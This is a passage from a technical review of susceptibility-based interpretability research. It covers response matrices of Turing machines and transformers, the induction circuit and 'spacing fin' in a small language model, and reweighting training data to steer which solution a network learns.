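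A path-separable machine satisfies the bound at any number of samples, because the loss on the relevant inputs is exactly zero in every draw. This result therefore tests the computer code more than the method. The results for the other machines are more informative about the method, because the theorem does not guarantee that they exceed the bound. In the blocks that exceeded it, the third singular value was typically about half the largest, which is too large for sampling noise to explain. So within this set of programs, the response matrix alone is enough to tell whether a machine keeps accepted and rejected inputs apart.

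This sharp threshold depends on exact zeros, which transformers do not have. A head usually affects every prediction at least slightly, so one would have to decide how small the third singular value must be to count as zero. In Baker and colleagues' small transformer, the pattern common to all heads is so strong that many blocks would look nearly low-rank whether or not the network has modules.

### Equivalent subroutines and symmetry

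The two subroutines in the controller machine do the same job on different symbols. Exchange A with 0, B with 1 and $s_1$ with $s_2$, and the table of rules comes out unchanged. A second theorem of Snikkers and colleagues says that the response matrix then has the same symmetry. If $a$ exchanges the symbols and $s$ the states, then

$$\chi_x^{(\sigma,q)} = \chi_{a(x)}^{(a(\sigma),\,s(q))},$$

where $(\sigma,q)$ is the rule for symbol $\sigma$ in state $q$. The response of the letter subroutine's rules to letter inputs therefore matches the response of the digit subroutine's rules to digit inputs, entry by entry. The proof relabels the noisy machines inside the posterior average, so the input distribution, the prior and the simulation of the noisy machine must all treat the exchanged symbols and states alike.

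This prediction tests the estimates, because sampling noise breaks the symmetry. Snikkers and colleagues measured how much of a matrix's squared size changes sign under the exchange, a share that is zero under perfect symmetry. For the controller machine, the share was 0.016, compared with 0.253 when they exchanged the symbols but not the states, which is not a symmetry of that machine. Over the whole set, the median was about 0.015 for machines with a given symmetry and between 0.18 and 0.19 for those without it. These medians come from a simulation that meets the theorem's conditions. Most of the experiments used a simulation that does not meet them, but showed the same separation.

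The method can also reveal some of this without guessing beforehand what to look for. Snikkers and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the matrices of all 38,019 machines. The leading direction correlated at −0.97 with how much accepted and rejected inputs share states. Relabelling a machine's rules moved it to approximately its mirror image in the plane of the next two directions. But this analysis compares thousands of programs for one task, whereas structural inference usually has to find the modules of a single network from its own matrix.

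These results also depend on temperature. Most use an inverse temperature of 30, but when Snikkers and colleagues varied it from 1 to 1,000, some groups of machines separated only at 1,000. They used trial and error to find the rules that distinguish the groups, so those explanations are less certain than the theorems.

### Networks trained on physical simulations

Hitchcock and colleagues trained networks on data from simulated physical systems and measured susceptibilities during training, whereas the Turing machines were not trained. Their observable is always the loss on some dataset, and in one experiment only the attention weights are free to vary.

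The percolation experiment introduced earlier uses 16×16 grids, each with an occupied path from bottom to top, and $h$ sets their density. A transformer with 15 million parameters reads the sites row by row from the bottom and predicts whether the next one is occupied. It also receives $h$, which ranged uniformly from 0.35 to 0.6 in training.

The susceptibility of the loss to $h$ was negative below 0.475, the middle of that range, and positive above it, and it shrank towards zero as training went on. Hitchcock and colleagues take this as a sign of calibration, because the network is best suited to grids of average density early in training and fits the whole range later. The pattern has little to do with percolation, since most sites can be occupied or empty without breaking the path, and these sites account for most of the loss.

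Hitchcock and colleagues therefore isolated the critical sites, those that must be occupied for a path to remain possible, given the sites already seen. These sites contributed positively to the susceptibility at every density, and most for sparse grids. The researchers concluded that sparse grids make percolation easier to learn, and tested this by retraining the network on data weighted towards sparse or dense grids. To measure what each version had learned, they gave it the bottom eight rows of 16,384 grids, let it complete the rest, and recorded the height of the tallest connected cluster. As predicted, the networks trained on sparser data learned to continue the path sooner.

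This prediction about an intervention was correct, but it covered only the direction of the effect. One could also have guessed the direction from the data, since a path through a sparse grid has fewer alternatives and probably more critical sites. Simpler measurements did somewhat worse. The loss did not change steadily with density, and the size of its gradient did not order the densities consistently. The dot product between the gradient of the loss at a given density and the gradient at critical sites did, but it changed sign twice while the network was learning percolation and separated the densities less clearly.

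The other experiment simulates 64 particles falling and colliding in a box. A transformer with about 433,000 parameters predicts their positions and velocities a short time later. This system has no natural parameter like $h$, so Hitchcock and colleagues created one by weighting each state in proportion to $e^{h\psi}$, where $\psi$ is the state's total collision force. A small positive $h$ makes states with strong collisions more common.

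With only the attention heads free to vary, the susceptibility was positive early in training, meaning that more collisions would raise the average excess loss. It turned negative at about the time when the error on colliding particles fell sharply. When all the weights were free to vary, the susceptibility stayed flat. A change can therefore show up in the susceptibility of one part of the network but not in that of the whole network.

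This test does not show that the change of sign was specific to the attention heads. Information passes between particles in this network only through attention, so the heads had to take part in predicting collisions. Hitchcock and colleagues compared the heads with the full network but not with the MLP blocks, which might have shown the same change. They also did not systematically study how the results depend on the sampler settings, although they chose those settings by the stability of the sampled loss, not by the susceptibilities.

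In both experiments, the physical rules were known in advance, but the internal organisation of the networks was not. Path lengths and collision errors provided independent measures of what the networks could do. Hitchcock and colleagues treated all the attention heads as one component and did not build a response matrix over separate parts. Their study supports using susceptibilities to track the learning of a known skill, but it does not test whether susceptibilities recover modules.

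### The analyst's choice of components

In the Ising and Turing machine experiments, the researchers knew which units to measure. Elliott and Murfet drew their three regions along the wall they had built, and in a Turing machine each rule is a natural unit. A trained language model does not come divided into such units. Attention heads are convenient because the architecture defines them, but a head may serve several functions, and a function may be spread over parts of many heads.

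The lattice shows how much can depend on this choice. If someone who did not know about the wall had treated B and C as one region, the covariances would have added, giving probe $A_1$ a value of about 18 for the combined region and $A_2$ about 17. The probes in B and C would all have high values for it too. The matrix would no longer show the wall, and more sampling would not reveal it. Similarly, a response matrix over attention heads can group the heads but can't reveal a boundary within a head.

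These tests also don't show that training produces separable modules. The experimenters put the wall there by hand and took the programs from an exhaustive list. For language models, the closest substitute for a fully known structure is a known circuit, such as the induction circuit. That circuit covers only a few heads, so even a perfect match would leave most of the grouping unchecked.

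## Measurements on a two-layer language model, during and after training

Baker and colleagues first applied structural inference to a language model so small that other researchers had already studied all its attention heads. It has two layers with eight heads each, no MLP blocks and about 3 million parameters. Hoogland and colleagues had trained it for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, for an earlier study of how language models develop. Its vocabulary has 5,000 tokens, a tenth of GPT-2's, so its tokenizer splits many words into pieces, such as "wavelength" into "wa", "vel" and "ength".

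### The earlier map of the heads

Researchers label each head by its layer and its position in that layer, both counted from zero, so 1:6 is the seventh head of the second layer. Wang and colleagues had sorted the sixteen heads into four types before anyone measured a susceptibility.

| Type | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0:1, 0:4 | attend to the token just before |
| Current-token | 0:5 | attends to the current token |
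| Induction | 1:6, 1:7 | continue repeated sequences |
| Multigram | 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6, 0:7 and 1:0 to 1:5 | help predict common sequences |

A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, usually three or four in this work, which may have other tokens in between. The multigram heads are all those that did not fit another type, and ablating them mostly harms the prediction of multigrams. Ablations identified three of these heads, 0:7, 1:3 and 1:5, as helping to predict closing brackets. Head 1:4 seems to specialise in verbs with a particle, such as "pick it up", and in the punctuation of web addresses.

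Wang and colleagues also tracked each head's refined LLC through training. The curves were similar at first and then separated, and a standard clustering algorithm sorted them into groups that matched the heads' types. In the second layer, heads with higher values had memorised more multigrams, while heads with lower values followed simpler rules such as induction or bracket matching.

They found evidence that multigram heads in the two layers work together. Late in training, replacing the outputs of the first-layer multigram heads with average values, only in the input to head 1:5, raised the loss on nested brackets. The effect on brackets without nesting was small by the end of training, so 1:5 seems to depend on the first-layer heads only for the harder task.

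The head types come from attention patterns and ablations, neither of which uses a posterior, so they provide an independent check on susceptibilities. But the check was not blind, because three people worked on both studies, and Baker and colleagues knew the map when they interpreted their results.

### Three components of the response matrix

Baker and colleagues applied principal component analysis to each layer's standardised response matrix at the end of training, using 20,000 tokens from each dataset. The analysis finds the weighted combination of heads along which the tokens differ most, then the combination that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Each component gives every head a weight, called its loading, and every token a score.

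To interpret a component, the researchers took the tokens with the largest positive and negative scores and counted how many belonged to each of six categories. Most of the categories concern a token's place in a word or its punctuation. A token belongs to the induction category if it completes a pair that has already occurred in the context, and if the pair's second token follows the first no more than 5 per cent of the time in general. The 5 per cent limit excludes pairs that the network could predict without using the earlier occurrence.

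| Component | Variance, layer 0 | Variance, layer 1 | Tokens with extreme scores | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | word endings, induction and closing brackets against word starts and spaces | all load alike |
| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | word endings against induction | 0:1, 0:4, 0:5 and 1:6, 1:7 against the rest |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | closing brackets at the negative end | positive on five heads, including 0:7, 1:3, 1:4 and 1:5 |

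Baker and colleagues interpret the first component as word segmentation because it separates tokens that start a word from tokens that finish one. A network that receives words in pieces has to learn where words begin and end, as infants do with speech.

The baseline term might explain the same pattern more simply, because it raises every head's susceptibility on tokens whose loss jumps when all the weights are disturbed. The most positive tokens for many heads include "ength" after "wavel", "nces" after "differe", and "://" after "http". The context makes these continuations nearly certain, so it would be odd for every head to suppress them. The most negative tokens include spaces, "of" and "is", which are so common that even a badly disturbed network might give them a reasonable probability. Disturbing all the weights would then raise the loss much more on tokens like "ength" than on spaces.

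Baker and colleagues report that susceptibilities barely correlate with the loss on a token. This does not rule out the explanation, because the baseline depends on how much the loss rises under disturbance, not on its starting value. Repeating the analysis without the baseline would show whether the explanation is correct and would require no new sampling.

The main result is the second component, which has positive loadings on exactly five heads: the two induction heads in layer 1, and the two previous-token heads and the current-token head in layer 0. The chance of picking these five by drawing two heads from layer 1 and three from layer 0 at random is 1 in 1,568.

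That figure somewhat understates the probability of getting this result by chance. The textbook induction circuit has previous-token heads and induction heads but no current-token head, and *Embryology of a Language Model* states that its definition adds the current-token head. If we count only the four textbook heads as a success and treat the fifth as an extra, the probability rises to about 1 in 260, which still makes luck a poor explanation.

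The analysis also treats the two layers separately, so the loadings give one group of heads per layer but cannot show on their own that the groups work together. The two groups are similar in that the second component for each layer contrasts induction tokens with word endings. Someone who did not already know about induction circuits would need other methods to show that one group feeds the other.

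Baker and colleagues conclude that the induction circuit expresses induction patterns and the remaining heads suppress them, but the component supports only a comparison between heads. Once the first component has captured what all the heads share, the loadings of any later component must nearly cancel, so some heads will have positive loadings and others negative ones whatever the network does. On patent texts, the raw susceptibilities of the layer 1 multigram heads shift upwards for induction tokens, but so do those of 1:6, an induction head. By the sign convention, that would mean 1:6 suppresses the pattern it predicts. It is safer to say that the induction heads have lower susceptibilities on these tokens than their neighbours do.

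Baker and colleagues describe the third component's match with the earlier findings as weaker than the match for induction. All three known bracket heads load on this component in the same direction, and closing brackets appear at one end of it in both layers. But head 1:4 also loads on it, for reasons they call unclear, and the other tokens involved differ between the layers.

### The variance objection

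The first component accounts for 99.14 per cent of the variance in layer 1, which implies that the susceptibilities of two heads in that layer have an average correlation of about 0.99. The average in layer 0 is about 0.95. The division between induction heads and multigram heads therefore comes from small departures from a pattern that all the heads share, and it is reasonable to ask whether departures this small are meaningful.

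A component can be real even if it explains only a small share of the variance. We can learn little about the others from the size of the first component, especially if it comes from the baseline, so it is better to check whether the second component stands out from the variance that remains. If the seven components after the first divided that variance equally, each would have 14 per cent of it. The induction component has 39 per cent in layer 0 and 45 per cent in layer 1, well above an equal share. The bracket component has 16 per cent in layer 0 and 13 per cent in layer 1, close to an equal share.

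Baker and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the choice of tokens. They repeated the analysis on ten independent sets of 20,000 tokens per dataset and found that the loadings varied little. This rules out the particular choice of tokens as the source of the result. It doesn't rule out errors in the sampled weights, which would persist with new tokens.

Sampling error still seems an unlikely source of the second component. Each head has its own sampling chains, so a chance error in one head's chains should set that head apart from all the others, not put both induction heads on the same side. This argument does not apply to the third component in layer 0, because 0:7 is the only known bracket head there.

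The four training runs provide stronger evidence. Baker and colleagues analysed three more networks with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. Different heads perform these roles in each network.

| Run | Previous-token | Current-token | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

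In every run, the heads of the induction circuit had positive loadings on the second component. All runs used the same sampler settings. The architecture doesn't favour any head over another in the same layer, so the method must have detected what the heads had learned. Baker and colleagues make no such claim for the bracket component.

They also analysed the whole course of training, using susceptibilities to whole datasets instead of single tokens. They took measurements at 29 checkpoints and stacked them all into one matrix with a column for each of the 16 heads. The first three components explained 85.78, 10.76 and 1.63 per cent of the variance. All heads load on the first. The second has strong negative loadings on the multigram heads of layer 1 and a strong positive loading on head 0:1. The third has strong negative loadings on heads 1:6 and 1:7.

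This analysis again separates the multigram heads from the induction heads in layer 1, and the component that separates them explains a much larger share of the variance than in the first analysis. The apparent size of the modular signal therefore depends partly on what goes into the matrix. The agreement does not extend to layer 0, where the previous-token head 0:4 has no strong loading on either component, and the current-token head loads on the third component with the opposite sign to the induction heads. Baker and colleagues claim only the separation in layer 1, which is all that these results support. The analysis is also not fully independent of the first one, since the susceptibility to a dataset is an average of per-token susceptibilities and both come from the same kind of sampling.

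### Hand-made categories and the comparison with ablation

A separate objection is that Baker and colleagues chose the six token categories with particular patterns in mind, so they were prepared to find, for example, an induction component. But the categories cannot have produced the grouping of heads, because the analysis doesn't use them to compute the loadings. They affect only how people name the components. A component that follows some property outside the list would still be named after the listed category that overlapped with it most.

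Some of the labels also depend on text that is not available to the network when it predicts the token. For example, a token counts as a word ending only if a space, a bracket or certain other punctuation follows it. If word endings have distinctive susceptibilities, the cause must be something correlated with being a word ending, such as how well the earlier pieces of the word determine the rest.

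Attempts to explain a head's response to a whole dataset by the dataset's tokens have had mixed success. Head 0:1 responds far more negatively to code than the other heads do, though not to legal text or to discussions on the forum Hacker News. Baker and colleagues traced part of this to spaces. A sample of 163,000 tokens of code contained 43,000 spaces, compared with 32,000 for legal text and 16,000 for Hacker News. The average susceptibility to a space was −1.89 for head 0:1 and −1.49 for head 0:0. That difference accounts for about 17,000 of the 60,000 gap between the two heads' total negative susceptibility. The rest is still unexplained, and the comparison uses raw values, whose scales differ between heads.

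Susceptibilities for single tokens can reveal differences within a category. For the induction head 1:7, a slash in a web address typically has a positive susceptibility, while a slash in an "either/or" phrase has a negative one.

The grouping of heads agrees with a map that relied partly on ablation, yet the susceptibilities of single tokens barely correlate with the effect of ablation on those tokens. These findings are compatible because Baker and colleagues correlated the raw susceptibilities, in which the shared pattern is by far the largest part, and tested heads 0:0 and 1:2, neither of which belongs to the induction circuit. A fairer test would first remove the shared pattern, then check whether the tokens on which head 1:6 differs from its neighbours are the ones that become harder to predict when that head is ablated.

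The paper gives one example, a passage of legal text, in which the measures differ visibly. The susceptibilities of head 1:4 pick out repeated sequences, but the ablation effects and losses do not. The susceptibilities clearly contain information that the other two measures lack. The example doesn't show whether that information is about what head 1:4 does, because induction tokens tend to have positive susceptibilities for all heads.

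The refined LLC curves had already separated the types of head. The response matrix also links each group to the tokens that set it apart, and does so for all the heads from one set of measurements. With refined LLCs, Wang and colleagues had to choose a dataset first and then inspect examples by hand to work out what a head was responding to.

### Mapping the tokens

*Embryology of a Language Model*, by three of the same researchers and Andrew Gordon, looks instead for groups of tokens. Each token in its context has 16 susceptibilities, one per head, which serve as its coordinates in a 16-dimensional space. Two tokens are close together if each head responds similarly to both. The study tracked how the arrangement of 260,000 tokens changed during training.

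The researchers could not plot 16 dimensions directly, so they used UMAP, a method biologists often use to display the activity of thousands of genes in single cells. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours, then places the points in two or three dimensions so that linked points end up close together.

UMAP is designed to keep neighbouring points together but does not preserve the overall layout, so the distance between two separate groups in these pictures means little. It also spreads points at a fairly even density, which can make a tight cluster look loose. If it is set to use too few neighbours, it can split a continuous cloud into false clusters.

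The researchers used 45 neighbours for their published pictures, but also made versions with as few as 15 and, on a smaller sample of tokens, with the equivalent of 8,000. They dismissed any feature that did not appear in all of them. The features they discuss are large, and they checked several against averages that do not involve UMAP. These checks guard reasonably well against distortion by UMAP, but they cannot correct errors in the susceptibilities themselves, which the researchers estimated with the same sampler settings as Baker and colleagues.

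At the end of training, the map is a long, thin body striped by token category, which the researchers call the rainbow serpent. Its length follows the first principal component, which accounts for 95.19 per cent of the variance. Tokens at one end have high susceptibilities for all heads, and those at the other have low ones. The second component, which accounts for 2.62 per cent, runs across the body from induction tokens on one side to word endings on the other.

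### What appeared, and when

Hoogland and colleagues had divided this network's training into five stages, using turning points in its LLC. The study mapped the tokens at the end of four of these stages.

| Training step | What the network had learned, from earlier work | Arrangement of the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | common pairs of tokens | thin body, hardly any sorting by category |
| 9,000 | multigrams; previous-token heads were forming | some spacing tokens form a separate cluster; the main body is still mixed |
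| 17,500 | induction heads | thicker body, with induction tokens along one side |
| 49,900 | end of training | clear stripes of most categories |

The thickening between steps 9,000 and 17,500 coincides with the appearance of the induction heads. With this thickening, the share of the variance among induction tokens that lies along the second component rose from 2.3 to 6.4 per cent.

Earlier studies had dated the induction circuit without using a posterior. They measured how much the induction heads read from what the previous-token heads write into the residual stream, which rose gradually from about step 2,000 and faster from about step 8,500. They also measured how strongly the induction heads attend to the token after an earlier copy of the current one, which changed mostly between steps 8,500 and 17,500. The average susceptibility for induction tokens was small and negative until about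 step 2,000, then rose slowly, and rose rapidly from shortly before step 10,000. The susceptibilities therefore date the circuit's growth about as well as the older measures do. Hitchcock and colleagues found a similar match in timing in their particle simulation, where the response of the attention heads changed sign as the network learned to handle collisions.

The loadings do not fully support the claim that the thickening is a direct consequence of the induction circuit. In this study both layers share one matrix, and its second component has broadly positive loadings in layer 0 and negative ones in layer 1. The previous-token and current-token heads have the largest loadings in layer 0, and the induction heads have the least negative loadings in layer 1. So the component mainly contrasts the two layers, and the circuit's heads stand out only relative to other heads in their own layer.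 Part of the thickening may reflect a growing difference between the layers. The other three runs show the same pattern of loadings, so it is not specific to one network.

The averages also complicate the interpretation of susceptibilities as expression and suppression. The susceptibilities for induction tokens rise in both layers as the circuit forms. If a positive value means suppression, the network as a whole appears to suppress repeated sequences more strongly just as it is learning to continue them. The baseline could explain the rise. Once the network has learned to predict these tokens from their context, disturbing its weights increases its loss on them more, which raises the susceptibility of every head. On that reading, the rise is a sign of learning, but it does not show which heads learned.

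A coincidence in timing also cannot show that the induction tokens in the data produced the circuit. Testing that requires retraining on reweighted data, as in *Patterning*.

### The spacing fin

The map's most interesting feature, which nobody had been looking for, is a flat sheet of spacing tokens (spaces, tabs and newlines) that sticks out from the body at the end of training. The researchers call it the spacing fin. Its tokens follow other spacing tokens, and the further out a token lies, the more of them it follows. Some at the edge follow hundreds of spaces.

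The fin developed in stages. From about step 1,000, the susceptibilities for spacing tokens fell in both layers, and by step 9,000 some of these tokens had separated from the body. The separation also appeared when the researchers raised the number of neighbours from 45 to 125. By step 17,500 the separated cluster had joined the body at one end, next to ordinary single spaces. It later also joined at the other end, near the newlines.

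The fin does not appear in a plot of the first three principal components, where its tokens sit in a dense clump. Whatever separates them must lie in later components, none of which explains more than 0.33 per cent of the variance. The UMAP plot alone would be weak evidence, but the heads' average susceptibilities, which are calculated without UMAP, also change with the number of preceding spacing tokens. The dependence on that number is therefore real in these estimates, even if the fin's shape is partly an effect of UMAP.

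The study infers that the network develops a structure, perhaps spread across many heads, for distinguishing and counting spacing tokens. It acknowledges that it does not explain how this structure works, although its abstract mentions uncovering novel mechanisms.

Counting is only one possible explanation. Another space becomes easier to predict as a run of spaces gets longer, so the network could become more confident without keeping count, and its heads' susceptibilities would still change. To show that it counts, one would need to choose a task in which the exact number of spaces matters, such as predicting indentation in code, and find the heads whose removal hurts performance. The fin is a good reason to run such an experiment, but it doesn't yet establish a mechanism. It does show how the method might be useful, because someone searching for single circuits would have had no particular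 reason to start with runs of spaces.

The fin may also depend heavily on the tokeniser. With a vocabulary of only 5,000, many sentences contain separate tokens for spaces that a larger vocabulary would attach to words. In code, spacing tokens can be the most common category. The researchers acknowledge that a different tokeniser might produce different structures.

### Agreement between the four runs

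The maps of the other three networks look very similar. The same categories gather at the same ends, the stripes run the same way, and all four networks have a fin. The average susceptibilities also follow similar curves through training. Since the heads take on different roles in each network, the researchers suggest that the overall organisation follows from the architecture and the data, while which head takes on which role is arbitrary.

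Some of this similarity was expected, because the networks share their architecture, tokeniser and training data, and clusters of tokens can come largely from the data. The map at step 900 serves as a control. It shows little sorting by category, so the stripes must develop with training rather than come from the data alone. Another control would be the same kind of map made from a simpler measurement, such as the change in each token's loss after ablating each of the 16 heads. If the stripes and the fin also appeared in that map, they would still reflect what the network has learned, but susceptibilities would not be needed to see them.

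The runs differ most in how the fin develops. Spacing tokens form a cluster separate from the main body in the first and second networks but not in the third and fourth. The researchers did not study the later runs as closely and do not know the reason. Because two of the four networks developed a fin without this cluster, it cannot be a stage that every network of this kind has to pass through.

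## Intervention experiments: changing the training data to change the structure

The strictest of the four tests set out at the start is to run the calculation backwards. Researchers choose a change in the network, compute the change in the data that should produce it, and retrain. This test is the strictest because neither the sampler nor the person who named the groups of heads can make a retrained network match the prediction.

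George Wang and Daniel Murfet introduced this procedure in *Patterning* (January 2026) and tested it on two small problems. The machine-learning conference ICML accepted the paper that year. *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026), by Wang and colleagues, applies the procedure to a model with 9 billion parameters.

### Solving for the data

Let $X$ be the transpose of the response matrix, with one row per observable and one column per data point. Let $dq$ be a small change in the probability of each data point, and $d\mu$ the change it causes in the posterior averages of the observables.

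For a shift towards a probe, $dq = h(q'-q)$, and $X\,dq$ equals $h$ times the susceptibility, because the per-token values average to zero over $q$. Restoring the factor $n\beta$ gives

$$d\mu = n\beta\,X\,dq.$$

Structural inference studies $X$ itself, whereas patterning fixes $d\mu$ and solves for $dq$. Data points usually far outnumber observables, so many different changes in the data would produce the same response. Elliott and Murfet take the change with the smallest sum of squares, which the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse $X^\dagger$ provides:

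$$dq = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,X^\dagger d\mu, \qquad X^\dagger = X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}.$$

The second formula requires the rows of $X$ to be linearly independent. If no change in the data produces the target exactly, the pseudo-inverse gives the closest first-order match. Examples whose susceptibilities align with the target gain weight, and those whose susceptibilities point in the opposite direction lose weight.

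This can go wrong when $X$ has small singular values. In the singular value decomposition $X = \sum_\alpha \sigma_\alpha u_\alpha v_\alpha^\top$, changing the data along the pattern $v_\alpha$ moves the observables along $u_\alpha$ with strength $\sigma_\alpha$. Producing a given movement along $u_\alpha$ therefore takes a change in the data proportional to $1/\sigma_\alpha$, which is large when $\sigma_\alpha$ is small.

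Take two heads and two possible changes to the data, more repeated sequences and more brackets, and set $n\beta = 1$. Let

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1.05 & 0.95 \\ 0.95 & 1.05 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular value is 2 for the heads moving together and 0.1 for them moving apart. Raising both observables by 1 takes a data change of (0.5, 0.5), while raising the first by 1 and lowering the second by 1 takes a change of (10, −10), twenty times as large.

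Suppose sampling error shifts every entry by 0.025, so the estimated matrix has 1.025 on the diagonal and 0.975 elsewhere. The small singular value becomes 0.05, the formula gives (20, −20), and the heads move apart by twice the intended amount. With errors of 0.075, the estimate can have 0.975 on the diagonal and 1.025 elsewhere. The formula then gives (−20, 20), and both heads move the wrong way. For moving the heads together, the formula still gives (0.5, 0.5) in both cases.

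Elliott and Murfet therefore advise ridge regularisation, which replaces $X^\dagger$ with $X^\top(XX^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}$ for some $\lambda > 0$. Each factor $1/\sigma$ becomes $\sigma/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the factor for the strong direction barely changes, from 0.5 to 0.499, while the factor for the weak one falls from 10 to 5. The weak direction's factor can't exceed 5, however wrong the estimate of its singular value is. With one of the two faulty matrices, the heads now move by 0.4 in the right direction, and with the other they move by 0.4 in the wrong direction. Ridge regularisation limits how far the heads move in the wrong direction, but it can't restore a sign that sampling error has reversed, and even with the correct matrix it achieves only half of the intended movement.

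This matters for language models because contrasts between heads tend to be the weak directions. In Baker and colleagues' small transformer, the heads mostly respond together, as in the example. None of the experiments below uses ridge regularisation.

### Speeding up and suppressing the induction circuit

The easiest target is a single pattern $u_\alpha$, because the solution is then proportional to $v_\alpha$ and needs no further inversion. *Patterning* uses the second principal component of the two-layer transformer's response matrix. Tokens that continue a repeated sequence have strongly negative scores on this component.

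The researchers scored the training tokens using the original, fully trained network, then trained new networks from scratch, multiplying the loss on each token by a weight. Tokens with scores below −2 received the weight $a$, tokens with scores above 0 received the weight 1, and those in between received intermediate weights. The researchers trained four networks for each of $a$ = 0, 1, 2 and 4. The scored text was only enough for about 4,000 training steps, so each network trained on it several times, for about 20,000 steps in total. The networks with $a = 1$ control for this repetition.

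The prefix-matching score measured the outcome for induction heads, and the previous-token score measured it for previous-token heads. Both scores are based on attention patterns and do not involve a posterior.

| Weight $a$ | Induction heads | Average susceptibility for induction tokens | Variance on second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | hardly any form | about a tenth of the baseline | 0.98% |
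| 1 | usually one, sometimes two | baseline | 2.96% |
| 2 | form earlier, with higher scores | slightly higher, and rises sooner | 2.88% |
| 4 | form earlier, with higher scores; often three | slightly higher, and rises sooner | 2.16% |

The last column comes from one network per condition. The previous-token heads followed a similar pattern to the induction heads.

The effects went in the predicted direction, but their sizes were far from linear. Weights of 0, 2 and 4 change the baseline weight of 1 by −1, +1 and +3, so in a linear response the first two effects would be equal and opposite, and the third would be three times the second. Removing the tokens nearly eliminated the response, while adding weight mostly made it appear earlier and hardly raised its final size. The theory doesn't predict timing, because it compares settled distributions.

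The formal target was a change in the observables along $u_2$, not a change in the strength of a circuit. The observables are the heads' average excess losses, so moving them along $u_2$ means raising this quantity for some heads relative to others. The expectation that this would go with more or less induction is an interpretation based on the earlier measurements and is not part of the equation.

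The outcome was predictable without a response matrix. An induction head lowers the loss on repeated sequences, so if those tokens have no weight, a head that continues them hardly lowers the training loss. An obvious control would be to apply the same weights to every token that completes a repeated pair, the definition of induction tokens the researchers were already using. *Patterning* reports neither this control nor one that reweights randomly chosen tokens. Finding the tokens that complete repeated pairs would take almost no compute, whereas scoring the tokens took about 7.7 billion forward passes, or about 500 times the compute used to train the network.

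The intervention also had side effects. The baseline network had the lowest loss on the original text. Extra weight on induction tokens raised the loss, and setting $a = 0$ raised it the most. Setting $a = 0$ also somewhat changed the responses to word endings, numbers and opening brackets.

In two further experiments, the researchers altered the training text by hand, without using susceptibilities to choose the changes. Shortening every run of spaces to a single space dispersed the spacing fin in the map of tokens. Replacing half of the closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50 produced a new fin, ordered by the number of preceding brackets. These experiments confirm that the map depends on the training data. But the researchers drew the second map using the altered text, which contains long runs of brackets that the original text mostly lacks. Part of the new fin might appear even without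 retraining, and mapping the original network on the altered text would show whether it does.

### Choosing between two solutions to a parenthesis task

The other problem in *Patterning* comes from earlier work by Li and colleagues. A small transformer classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses by whether they are correctly nested. The string (())() is correct, but )( is not, even though it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The training data contain no incorrect strings with equal numbers of each, so two rules fit the data perfectly. The Nested rule checks the nesting, and the Equal-Count rule only compares the two totals.

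The omitted strings show which rule a network has learned. A network that follows Nested rejects them all and scores close to 1 on them, while one that follows Equal-Count accepts them and scores close to 0. Li and colleagues found that networks trained on the same data can learn either rule.

The idea for steering this choice comes from singular learning theory. If two solutions have equal loss, the posterior favours the one with the lower LLC by a factor of roughly $n^{\Delta\lambda}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\Delta\lambda$ is the difference between the LLCs. With 200,000 examples and a difference of 1, the odds are about 200,000 to one. To favour Nested, one would therefore look for data that raise Equal-Count's LLC relative to Nested's.

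The matrix $X$ has only two rows here, one for the whole network near each solution. Solving for a target that lowers the Nested observable and raises the Equal-Count one by the same amount gives each string $x$ a weight proportional to the gap

$$\chi^{\mathrm{EQ}}_x - \chi^{\mathrm{N}}_x,$$

provided that the two rows have equal norms. (*Patterning* also assumes that they are orthogonal, but this affects only the size of the solution.)

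This reasoning assumes that ordinary training selects between solutions as the posterior would, which the researchers call a hypothesis. It also assumes that a susceptibility gives the rate of change of the LLC, although the susceptibility omits one of the two terms in that rate. For a quadratic loss with a distance penalty, the susceptibility and the rate of change even have opposite signs. An example on which the loss curves more sharply than average has a negative susceptibility, yet giving it more weight raises the estimated LLC. It was therefore important that the researchers measured the LLCs directly on the changed data.

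They first computed susceptibilities for 1,024 training strings in 30 of Li and colleagues' networks. To approximate the two solutions, they averaged over the three networks with the highest accuracy on the omitted strings and the three with the lowest. The strings with the most extreme gaps included two recognisable kinds:

- "Almost nested" strings would be correct without the last two parentheses, both of them closing. Their susceptibility is higher for Nested.
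- "Almost equal" strings have two more of one parenthesis than of the other. Reading an opening parenthesis as a step up and a closing one as a step down, they also spend at least as much time below the starting level as above it. Their susceptibility is higher for Equal-Count.

Some of the most extreme strings at the Equal-Count end were correct and had no recognisable pattern. The researchers instead chose incorrect strings with gaps nearly as large, so human judgement also shaped the new data.

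The researchers then generated thousands of strings of each kind and used them to make two new datasets. For the first, they replaced 36,600 of the 100,000 incorrect strings with two copies each of 18,300 almost nested strings. For the second, they removed about two thirds of the incorrect strings and added four copies each of 19,000 almost equal strings.

As predicted, the almost nested strings raised the LLC of networks that followed Nested and hardly affected the LLC of those that followed Equal-Count. The researchers expected the almost equal strings to raise the LLC of the Equal-Count networks, but the LLC fell in all the networks, and most in the Nested ones. They suggest that the shift was too large for the linear approximation. However, they had selected the strings by the difference between two susceptibilities, which supports a prediction only about the difference between the LLCs.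 That difference changed in the predicted direction in both cases.

Finally, they trained 100 new networks on each dataset, using ten initialisations and ten orderings of the data.

| Training data | Mean accuracy on omitted strings | Rules learned |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | mostly Equal-Count, some Nested |
| More almost nested strings | 0.004 | Equal-Count in all 100 |
| More almost equal strings | 0.497 | more Nested than before |

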